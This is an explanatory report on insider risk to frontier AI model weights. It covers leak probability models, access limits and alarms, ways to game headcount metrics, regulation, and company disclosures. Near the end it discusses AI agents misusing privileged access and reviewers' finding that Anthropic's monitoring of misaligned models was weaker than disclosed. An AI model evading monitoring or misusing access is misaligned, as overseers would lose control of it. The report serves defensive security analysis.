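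| SL5: 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | 600 GB | 5 months |

Because the SL5 limit is a fixed number of gigabytes, it is 12 times the SL4 limit here. The two limits would be equal only for a 12-terabyte model. SL5 is stronger than it looks in the table, because an SL5 developer must also meet the SL4 limit on network connections, and several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network. Even so, a limit stated as a share of the weights is safer than a fixed number. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a threshold and would have each developer set one based on the size of its model.

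Each extra person makes a joint theft faster if researchers have separate output quotas, but not if a single cap covers everyone's output, though that person is still another possible thief. The experts who saw no need for deep cuts in access therefore have the strongest case where a developer enforces a total cap, and the weakest case for people who can read or copy the files, since one such person can take everything in an afternoon.

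### A simple model of the risk

For *N* people who each independently have a chance *p* of leaking the weights in a given year, Nevo's formula becomes:

**chance of at least one leak in the year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ**

The table assumes that *p* is 0.1% a year, a figure nobody has measured.

| People at the fictional developer | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
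| 12 on the access list | 1.2% | 5.8% |
| 35 who could act alone if grants and code changes needed a second person | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| 120 who can reach the weights by any path | 11.3% | 45.1% |

The formula can also be used to calculate how many people can have access at a given level of risk. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance of a leak each year. It can give access to 100 people if *p* is 0.01%, 10 if *p* is 0.1%, and only one if *p* is 1%. Two experts who accept the same risk could therefore recommend headcounts that differ tenfold because they disagree about how far to trust employees. RAND doesn't report whether its experts reasoned this way, but a tenfold difference in *p* is enough to produce a disagreement as wide as theirs.

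The assumption that people leak independently is wrong, and it can overstate the benefit of a shorter access list. Suppose that in 19 years out of 20 no one would leak the weights, but in the twentieth, perhaps during a bitter dispute over the company's direction, each person has a 2% chance of doing so. Each person's average risk is still 0.1% a year, but the yearly chance of at least one leak among 120 people is 4.6% instead of 11.3%, because the leakers tend to appear in the same year. Among 12 people, the chance is 1.1% instead of 1.2%. Cutting the list from 120 people to 12 would then make a leak about four times less likely, compared with more than nine times if people leaked independently.

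Shared grievances are a bigger problem for rules that require a second person's approval. In this example, any two employees are 20 times as likely to both turn dishonest in the same year as they would be if they acted independently. A developer that relies on such a rule should therefore worry more about events that upset many staff at once, and could review its access list after layoffs or a public dispute.

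People also don't all pose the same risk. Suppose five of the 120 each have a 1.25% chance of leaking the weights in a year, and the other 115 each have a 0.05% chance. The average is again 0.1%, but removing access for the five would cut the expected leaks by 52%, while removing it for 60 of the others would cut them by 25%. In practice no one knows who the five are. A developer can look for warning signs through screening and monitoring, but it also has reason to remove access for anyone whose work doesn't require it, however trustworthy they seem.

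The model fits disgruntled employees better than it fits spies. An intelligence service chooses its targets, and it may be able to approach only a few people a year. If it approaches five, and each has a 2% chance of agreeing, it has a 9.6% chance of recruiting at least one, whether the list has 12 names or 120. A shorter list can still help in a way the formula leaves out, because a developer can protect 12 people much more thoroughly than 120. At SL5, for example, RAND wants people who handle sensitive material to have physical protection and support from counterintelligence specialists.

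### What small numbers cost

Restricting access can badly hurt AI safety research, which involves testing the strongest models, examining their internals and retraining them to see how their behaviour changes. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues would confine work on a model's internals to isolated weight enclaves. It bans interactive coding there and requires staff to test and sign all code before it runs. A researcher who can now try an idea, look at the result and adjust it within minutes would have to wait for approval each time. If approval took one day, a series of 20 small experiments that now fills an afternoon would take about four working weeks.

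In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation of information common in US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also considered government security clearances too slow for the industry. Her warning about compartmentalisation is a weak argument against a short list of people who can copy the weights, because restricting what people may know and discuss is a much broader measure than restricting who can open certain files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that protecting ideas interferes with daily work more than protecting weights, since ideas exist in conversations, documents and people's heads, while a developer can keep weights in a few places.

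The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *Protecting Against Leakers* that requiring two people for a task can double personnel costs. He also warns that giving employees only the information they need can hold back an organisation whose needs keep changing.

Enough people need access for the developer to respond to emergencies, which sets a minimum number. A week has 168 hours, so keeping two authorised people at a site around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week. If each person works 40 hours a week, the site needs nine people, or ten if each is away one week in eight. Three sites with separate teams would need 30. A developer that only needs people on call can manage with fewer, because they can sleep between incidents.

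Requiring a second person's approval can also delay the response to an attack in progress. The draft standard repeats NIST's warning that organisations should consider this risk where public or environmental safety requires immediate action. One solution is to let a single engineer shut a system down but require two to open it again, since a shutdown might interrupt a service but doesn't give anyone the weights.

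A very short list also makes the company dependent on the few people on it. At SL5, RAND would remove every way to recover a lost key, so if the only holder lost it, the data would be unrecoverable. Splitting the key among five people so that any three can use it together is better than giving several people complete copies, which any of them could use alone. A dishonest keyholder would then need two accomplices. If each person has a 5% chance of being unavailable on a given day, fewer than three will be available on about one day in 900.

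Small groups make collusion easier too. The same NIST guidance suggests rotating the people who approve requests. If software picks two approvers at random for each request, two conspirators in a group of three will be picked together about once every three requests. In a group of 12, which has 66 possible pairs, they will be picked together about once every 66 requests.

These drawbacks differ by type of access, so the limits should too. A limit in the low tens of people looks workable for making full copies, because few jobs include this occasional task and ten people can cover it day and night. That limit looks much too low for researchers who run code with limited output. For them, a strict cap on total output can improve security more than removing the 40th researcher.

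### The NSA's planned cut

The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced a much larger cut in 2013, after its former contractor Edward Snowden disclosed classified documents. According to The Fiscal Times, Snowden had been one of about 1,000 system administrators at the agency. Its director, Keith Alexander, said he was reducing their number by about 90%. The Washington Times (2013) reported that the cuts would happen over the following years, and that a cloud system would replace people in moving and storing sensitive data.

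The plan would have left about 100 administrators. If each administrator had a 0.1% chance of leaking secrets in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak under the simple risk model would be 63% before the cut and 9.5% after it. Schneier thought that limiting the number of trusted people was the best defence, but that the NSA had acted too late.

Snowden's case, one leaker among 1,000 administrators, matches the 0.1% figure but doesn't confirm it. The administrators had worked there for varying lengths of time, and the agency's numbers became news only because one of them leaked. Alexander's announcement shows that the head of a large intelligence agency believed it could run its networks with far fewer administrators. It was a statement of intent, not evidence that the agency made the cut or that leaks became rarer.

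Automation can also move access from one group to another. Suppose 900 of 1,000 administrators lose their access, and software takes over their work. If 200 engineers can each change that software without approval, 300 people can reach the data, and the cut is 70% rather than 90%. An AI developer that announces a similar cut should therefore publish the number of people with effective access before and after, using the same definition both times.

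### Setting warning levels

A useful warning arrives while there is still time to act. The developer can calculate when that is:

**warning level = limit − (expected growth per month × months needed to respond)**

Suppose each list grows by two people a month, and removing unneeded access takes three months because managers have to find other ways for people to do their work. The warning should then come six people below the limit. The fictional developer could use these levels:

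| Type of access | Warning | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Running code with limited output | 94 people | 100 people |
| Working on an isolated network | 44 people | 50 people |
| Making copies | 14 people | 20 people |
| Reading the files from an ordinary computer | Any increase | 72 people now, falling to zero by a fixed date |
| Administering the directory of accounts and groups | Any increase | 5 people |
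| Reaching the weights alone by any path | Any increase | 120 people now, then 35 once grants and code changes need a second person |

The first three limits are RAND's, and the others start from the fictional developer's present numbers. For reading the files, a schedule works better than an immediate limit of zero. The limit might fall from 72 to 40 after three months and to zero after nine, with an alarm whenever the developer misses a date. Zero is correct in principle, but people would soon ignore an alarm that sounded every day for a year.

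Customers who only query the model don't need a headcount limit, because one more customer barely changes the risk to the weights. An unusual volume of queries is a better warning sign than a rise in the number of customers.

An absolute limit on how many people have access doesn't detect sudden changes below that limit. If the fictional developer replaced all 12 people with standing access in one month, the total would still be 12, even though 12 new people had gained access. The developer should set a separate alarm for the number of people who gain access, without subtracting those who lose it.

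The number of people who gain access each month varies by chance. If the average is two, and they gain access at unrelated times, an alarm set at five or more would sound by chance about once every 19 months, and one set at six or more about once every five years. But people often gain access together, for example when a new team starts work. The alarm should still sound then, because someone ought to confirm that the whole team needs access. For a small group such as the five directory administrators, a single addition deserves a review.

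Some events call for immediate escalation, whatever the counts show:

- someone makes a copy of the weights without the required approvals
- an administrator gives their own account access to the weights
- someone switches off logging, or bypasses the rule that two people must approve a change
- an account belonging to a former employee or contractor opens the files
- someone uses an emergency account
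- the software that protects the weights no longer matches its approved reference copy

RAND notes that the last event, a mismatch, could be a simple mistake, but says the developer still has to find and correct it because small errors can gradually weaken security.

The response should depend on the type of alarm. When a count reaches its warning level, its owner could have a week to explain the rise and propose removals. When it reaches the limit, nobody new should gain access until someone loses it. A listed event needs a faster response, because a thief can copy a compressed model in about an hour. The security team should suspend the access before investigating, unless the log already shows a declared emergency. Thiergart and colleagues also include suspending access among the responses to signs of an insider threat.

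The person who receives an alarm may also be the person who caused it. At SL4, RAND wants staff to know how to report suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. It also wants the security team to have a real veto over decisions that would weaken security. Without that power, the team could detect a breach of the limit but not stop an executive from approving more people.

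### How to game the counts

Managers who have to meet a target for the number of people with access have a reason to lower that number in the easiest way. They may remove access, but they may also just change how it is recorded. Each count therefore needs a second measure that would stay the same or get worse if only the records changed.

| Count | How to lower it without reducing the risk | Measure that exposes the trick |
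|---|---|---|
| Standing holders | Remove permissions just before the count and restore them afterwards | Person-hours of access |
| Eligible people | Add people automatically when they ask for access and remove them when they finish | Different people who held access during the month |
| People who can run code with limited output | Let a team send its work through one colleague's account | Output and working hours of each account |
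| People allowed on the isolated network | Bring the others in as escorted visitors | Hours that visitors spend in the room |
| People who can make copies | Have 20 people make copies for anyone who asks | Number of copies, and of people who requested them |
| Service accounts | Merge several accounts into one | Permissions held by the most powerful account |
| Accounts without an owner | Name one manager as the owner of them all | Accounts per owner |
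| Registered locations | Record an entire data centre as one location | People who administer each location |
| Unregistered copies | Search less storage | Share of storage searched, and share of planted files found |
| People with effective access | Declare that a firewall blocks their path | Number of paths left out, and the share that testers have tried |

Suppose the fictional developer removes its 12 standing holders' permissions on the last day of each 30-day month, when it counts them. It could then report zero standing holders. But their person-hours of access would fall only from 8,640 to 8,352, so anyone who sees this figure alongside the count will notice that access barely changed.

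A developer can reduce the number of people who can copy the weights without making them much safer, and this is harder to spot because it can look like good practice. Limiting copying to 20 people improves security if they examine each request and refuse some. But if they make every copy that 80 colleagues request, the limit adds a step but little protection. The number of requests and the share refused would help to distinguish the two cases.

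A developer can lower both a count and its paired measure by changing a definition, for example by no longer counting contractors or by deciding that last year's model no longer needs protection. When it changes a definition, it should recalculate the previous 12 months under the new one and show both versions. It should also record every change to a warning level and who approved it, because raising the level is the simplest way to stop an alarm from going off.

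A developer can't time permission changes to improve its count if it doesn't know which days will be counted. An auditor could choose a few random days each year and ask for the permissions in force on those days. The developer can reconstruct them if it keeps an uneditable log of every permission change.

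## What do laws require and companies disclose about weight access?

A developer can choose its own limits and alarms for access to its model weights. Rules in the EU, California and New York also affect that access, but none of them limits the number of people who can have it or requires a developer to publish that number.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, dangers that could spread widely through society. The Act gives few details, so independent experts wrote the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following this voluntary code. Appendix 4 of its safety and security chapter covers who and what can access the weights.

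The appendix requires signatories to protect "unreleased" weights until anyone can download them or the signatory has securely deleted them. Unreleased weights therefore include those of a model behind a paid chatbot and those of a retired model in an archive. A model is exempt if a more capable one is already free to download.

| Subject | What a signatory agrees to do | What this would involve at the fictional developer |
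|---|---|---|
| Copies | Keep a secure internal register of every device and location where weights are stored | Listing its stores, checkpoints and backups |
| Authorisation | Authorise only the people and software that need access, and check this at least every six months | Justifying access for 12 standing holders, 60 eligible people and 15 service accounts |
| Number of people | Limit how many people have access without a hardened interface | Reducing the 72 who can open the files or request permission to, with no stated target |
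| Background checks | Check employees and contractors who have access or "might reasonably obtain" it | Checking up to 120 people |
| Buildings | Admit only required staff to data centres, and inspect for unauthorised people and devices | Reviewing who holds a badge |

Of these rules, the limit on how many people can access the weights without a hardened interface comes closest to a cap on headcount. But the fictional developer could set its limit at 200 and still claim to have one. An official who objected could cite the Code's opening principles, under which signatories will often need to match at least the state of the art. RAND's figures of 100, 50 and 20 are an obvious benchmark, though the developer could reply that RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut access.

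The background checks cover the most people. They apply to anyone who might reasonably obtain access to the weights or to "systems that manage the access" to them. This includes the fictional developer's five identity administrators, and probably its 25 engineers and 18 host and backup administrators. To decide whom to check, the developer needs something close to a list of everyone with effective access. A signatory that takes this duty seriously will therefore know how many people have effective access, even if it never discloses the number.

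It is less clear whether a cloud company's technicians need background checks, because they are not the developer's employees and may not count as its contractors. The rule on data centres covers them, but it concerns whether they need to enter the building, not their backgrounds.

Unlike the 2023 White House commitment, the Code explicitly includes software among the things a developer must authorise. However, it requires developers to enforce that authorisation through multi-factor authentication, which usually means a password plus something like a security key, and a program running unattended can't touch a security key. The developer could instead require the machine to prove through attestation which software it is running, but the Code doesn't specify whether that would be enough.

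Signatories may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the fictional developer might argue that its four-hour grants expire too quickly to need a check every six months. That would be reasonable for the grants, but the developer would still have to check who is eligible to request them.

### Who has signed, and what the EU can enforce

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on access. Meta is not on the list but still has to comply with the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers who don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

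Meta promised the White House in 2023 that it would limit access to model weights to people whose jobs require it, but it has not accepted the EU's more detailed version of that commitment. xAI did not make the 2023 promise but has accepted the EU version.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC), the Commission's AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones. The office has therefore been able to act on new models only since August 2026. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There appears to be no public decision yet on what "limiting the number of people" requires, and signing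 the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The AI Office can learn much more than the public. Signatories give it their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of confirming them, and describe the security measures for each model. EU law keeps this information confidential. The Act also lets the Commission request information from a developer, so it could ask how many people can access the weights.

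### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Delaney and colleagues note that the law sets no minimum standard for these plans. A developer that promised to "restrict access to appropriate staff" and named a few security practices might well comply.

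The developer then has to follow its published framework, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a reason to avoid publishing numbers. A developer that promised to give no more than 50 people access could break the law by adding a 51st, but if it had promised only to restrict access to "appropriate staff", it could add hundreds and argue that they were all appropriate.

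SB 53 also covers the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require the summary to include a count of who has access to model weights.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law's definition covers the theft of weights only when it results in death or injury. If someone stole a copy of a model and quietly kept it, the developer might not have to report the theft under that part of the law. The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and names the theft of weights as an example.

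New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text as California's law, according to Delaney and colleagues, so it leaves the same gap on headcounts. It sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and is due to take effect in January 2027. Neither state requires a register of copies, a check of permissions every six months, or background checks for people who could obtain access.

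### A proposal to give regulators the counts

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed one kind of risk report that developers could use for all three sets of rules. The report would assess the dangers from misbehaving AI models and malicious insiders. For each danger, the developer would provide evidence about means, motive and opportunity. Evidence about opportunity would include the number of people with access, monitoring, approval rules and the results of simulated attacks.

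Developers would report approximately how many employees and contractors have each type of access, such as querying a model, fine-tuning it or accessing its weights. They would also report how many people can use versions with weaker safety filters, which a count of people with weight access leaves out.

Developers would send the access counts to regulators in a confidential annex, separate from the material on AI misbehaviour, which is more suitable for a public summary. A routine quarterly report could repeat most of the previous one and update figures such as the access counts. If a change undermined the argument that a model was safe to use internally, the developer would have 14 days to send a new assessment. A company that left out a type of evidence would have to explain why, so that the regulator could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

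Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum and, particularly for insider threats, beyond current industry practice. The proposal needs a more precise definition of access to weights, because the fictional developer could truthfully enter 12, 72 or 120 people. An approximate figure is enough for a regulator to see that the number is nearer 120 than 12, but only if everyone uses the same definition.

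A more useful annex for the fictional developer would contain several lines:

| What the annex reports | Figure |
|---|---|
| People who can open the files without a request | 12 |
| Other people who may request access | 60 |
| Everyone who could reach the weights by any path | 120 |
| People who could do so without anyone else's approval | 120 |
| Service accounts that can read the weights | 15 |
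| Cloud company staff who could reach readable weights | The cloud company's figure, or "unknown" |

The fourth figure would fall to 35 if the developer required a second person's approval for grants and code changes. A regulator that saw only the total number of people with effective access would miss this improvement.

### Should developers publish the counts?

The strongest reason for secrecy is that a malicious insider could use the information. Delaney and colleagues compare this information to the results of penetration tests, in which specialists attack a company's systems with its permission, because companies rarely publish those either. The comparison works well for details of how a company vets and monitors its staff, but less well for the number of people with access, because a spy who learns that 120 people can reach the weights still doesn't know who they are or how they could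 reach them.

Very small numbers are more sensitive. If a company disclosed that three people administer the system holding its encryption keys, a spy would know that each of them was worth a lot of effort to target. Job titles on a professional networking site might reveal their names. The public doesn't need this kind of breakdown, though a regulator does.

Published counts could also lead to unfair comparisons. If one developer reports all 120 people with effective access and a rival reports only the 12 on its access list, the more honest company would look ten times worse. Public criticism might push it to adopt the narrower definition or to remove access from safety researchers whose work is worth the risk. A common definition and an outside audit would make the counts more comparable, but journalists could still rank companies by a single number.

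But the public can't check a promise to limit access without some idea of how many people have it. For example, readers could judge Anthropic's 2025 argument for narrowing its promise about insiders if they knew whether 30 or 600 employees were capable of stealing the weights. Publishing the number would also let employees compare it with what they see at work and report a false one.

Leaving everything to regulators also has weaknesses. Delaney and colleagues point out that risk reports are useful only to the extent that the regulator can assess them. An agency with few security specialists might not recognise an alarming number. An agency that kept detailed annexes from every developer would also be an attractive target for spies.

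A reasonable compromise would be to publish ranges and give regulators the exact breakdown. Twice a year, developers could state whether fewer than 25, 25 to 99, 100 to 499, or at least 500 people have effective access, using a shared definition. The fictional developer would report 100 to 499, and only the regulator would see a rise from 120 to 450. A range would reveal little to an attacker, especially compared with the security measures some companies already describe publicly.

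### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has published more detail than most companies about how it protects its weights. Its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 protections describes two-party authorisation, controls on which software staff computers can run, and procedures for approving system changes. Anthropic acknowledged that the first version of these protections would "almost certainly not be perfect" and that it expected to correct them over time.

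Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten notable controls. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has explicitly approved can log in to systems containing model weights. Another control blocks people and programs from saving weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter, which should prevent some of the stray copies that a register would miss. Staff log in with hardware security keys that don't work on fake websites, and the company collects its logs centrally to look for unusual activity.

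An outsider can learn from these measures how an attack might fail, but not how many insiders could attempt one. Anthropic removed part of its note on second-person approval for public safety reasons, so the public can't tell whether the missing text describes who may approve requests. The company also states that defending against sophisticated insiders, including people who can merely request access, requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". If its controls can't reliably stop these people, the remaining risk depends heavily on how many of them there are.

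Anthropic is willing to publish some counts of people with unusual access, at least when those people only query its models. For example, it disclosed that one life-sciences company could exempt 10,000 users from Anthropic's filters.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by the company's own AI models. The February report had described weight security mainly as protection against human thieves. The August report is 186 pages long, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and covers February to July. According to The Next Web, it gives the number of contractors who obtained an API key only as "a few".

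Some of the security measures in Anthropic's policy are recommendations for the whole industry, not its own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi notes that those recommendations refer to RAND's SL4, so a reader could easily mistake that level for one Anthropic has committed to.

### What the other companies have published

The other six companies describe their approach in documents of varying detail. OpenAI's is *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). The others are Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, all in their 2025 versions. Companies revise these documents often, so the table covers only the versions listed here.

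| Company | Controls it names | What it says about limiting access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approval by more than one person, grants that expire, restricted outgoing connections | Staff should have the least access they need |
| Google DeepMind | Security levels based on RAND's, which rise with a model's capabilities | A 2024 version described stopping people outside the core research group from accessing weights on their own authority |
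| Meta | General protections against hacking and theft | A core research team for high-risk models, and a "small number of experts" for critical ones |
| Microsoft | Upkeep of access lists, layered defences, simulated attacks | Only core research, safety and security teams should reach the weights of its most capable models |
| Amazon | Encryption and its Nitro servers, which are designed to keep out Amazon's own staff | Access for people whose jobs require it, under its 2023 White House commitment |
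| xAI | Standards meant to prevent theft by a motivated attacker without state backing | A limited number of people without a hardened interface, under the EU's Code |

OpenAI's description is the most useful for understanding how someone gets access. More than one person has to approve a request to access storage that contains weights, and the access ends unless someone renews it. A reader can't tell from the description how many people are eligible, how long access lasts or how often approvers refuse.

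Meta and Microsoft say more about which groups should have access. But a "core research" team could contain 20 people or 400, and it can grow without the company changing its published policy. Meta's limit to a "small number of experts" applies only to models that Meta judges to pose a critical risk. A company could make either promise measurable by stating a maximum number of people.

Google DeepMind comes closest to implying a number of people with access to its weights, because its framework uses RAND's security levels. The framework recommends security generally aligned with SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. However, "generally aligned" lets Google follow the purpose of the level without accepting RAND's limits on how many people have access, and Google doesn't say in the framework that it has accepted them.

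None of the seven companies, including Anthropic, appears to have published the number of people who can access its weights. The available figures come from outsiders. Nevo said in 2024 that hundreds of people had access even at the most careful companies, while Habryka's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 50 to 3,000 depending on how access is defined. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the number of people with access at any of these companies has risen or fallen since 2023.

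### How independent assessors have scored the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman et al., 2025) turned the eight commitments into a rubric and used it to score 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI had the highest overall score, at 83%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on it, so the other five averaged a little over 50%.

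A zero in this study means that a company had disclosed nothing that earned a point, though its security could still be excellent. The score is a fair measure of how little the public can verify about the promise to limit access. An overall score can mislead, because a company can do well on the other seven commitments and reveal almost nothing about its weights.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues scored the written policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they decide who is responsible. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would have scored 52%.

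One of the most common weaknesses in the written policies that Stelling and colleagues scored was the lack of a numerical limit on acceptable risk. This matters for access because the number of people a developer can trust with the weights depends on what chance of a leak it will tolerate. Because the scores are for written policies, a low score doesn't establish that a company gives too many people access.

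METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, which included material missing from the public version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

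After seeing examples withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues believed that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They reviewed the behaviour of AI models and did not audit who could copy the weights. But monitoring is one of the main ways to notice an agent misusing its access, so weaker monitoring makes each agent with privileged access more dangerous. The finding is also a reason not to rely on public disclosures alone, since the withheld examples changed what informed readers concluded.

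Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for its future reviews. To verify an access count, a reviewer would need to see the permission exports, the grant log and the register of copies, and to choose which days to check.
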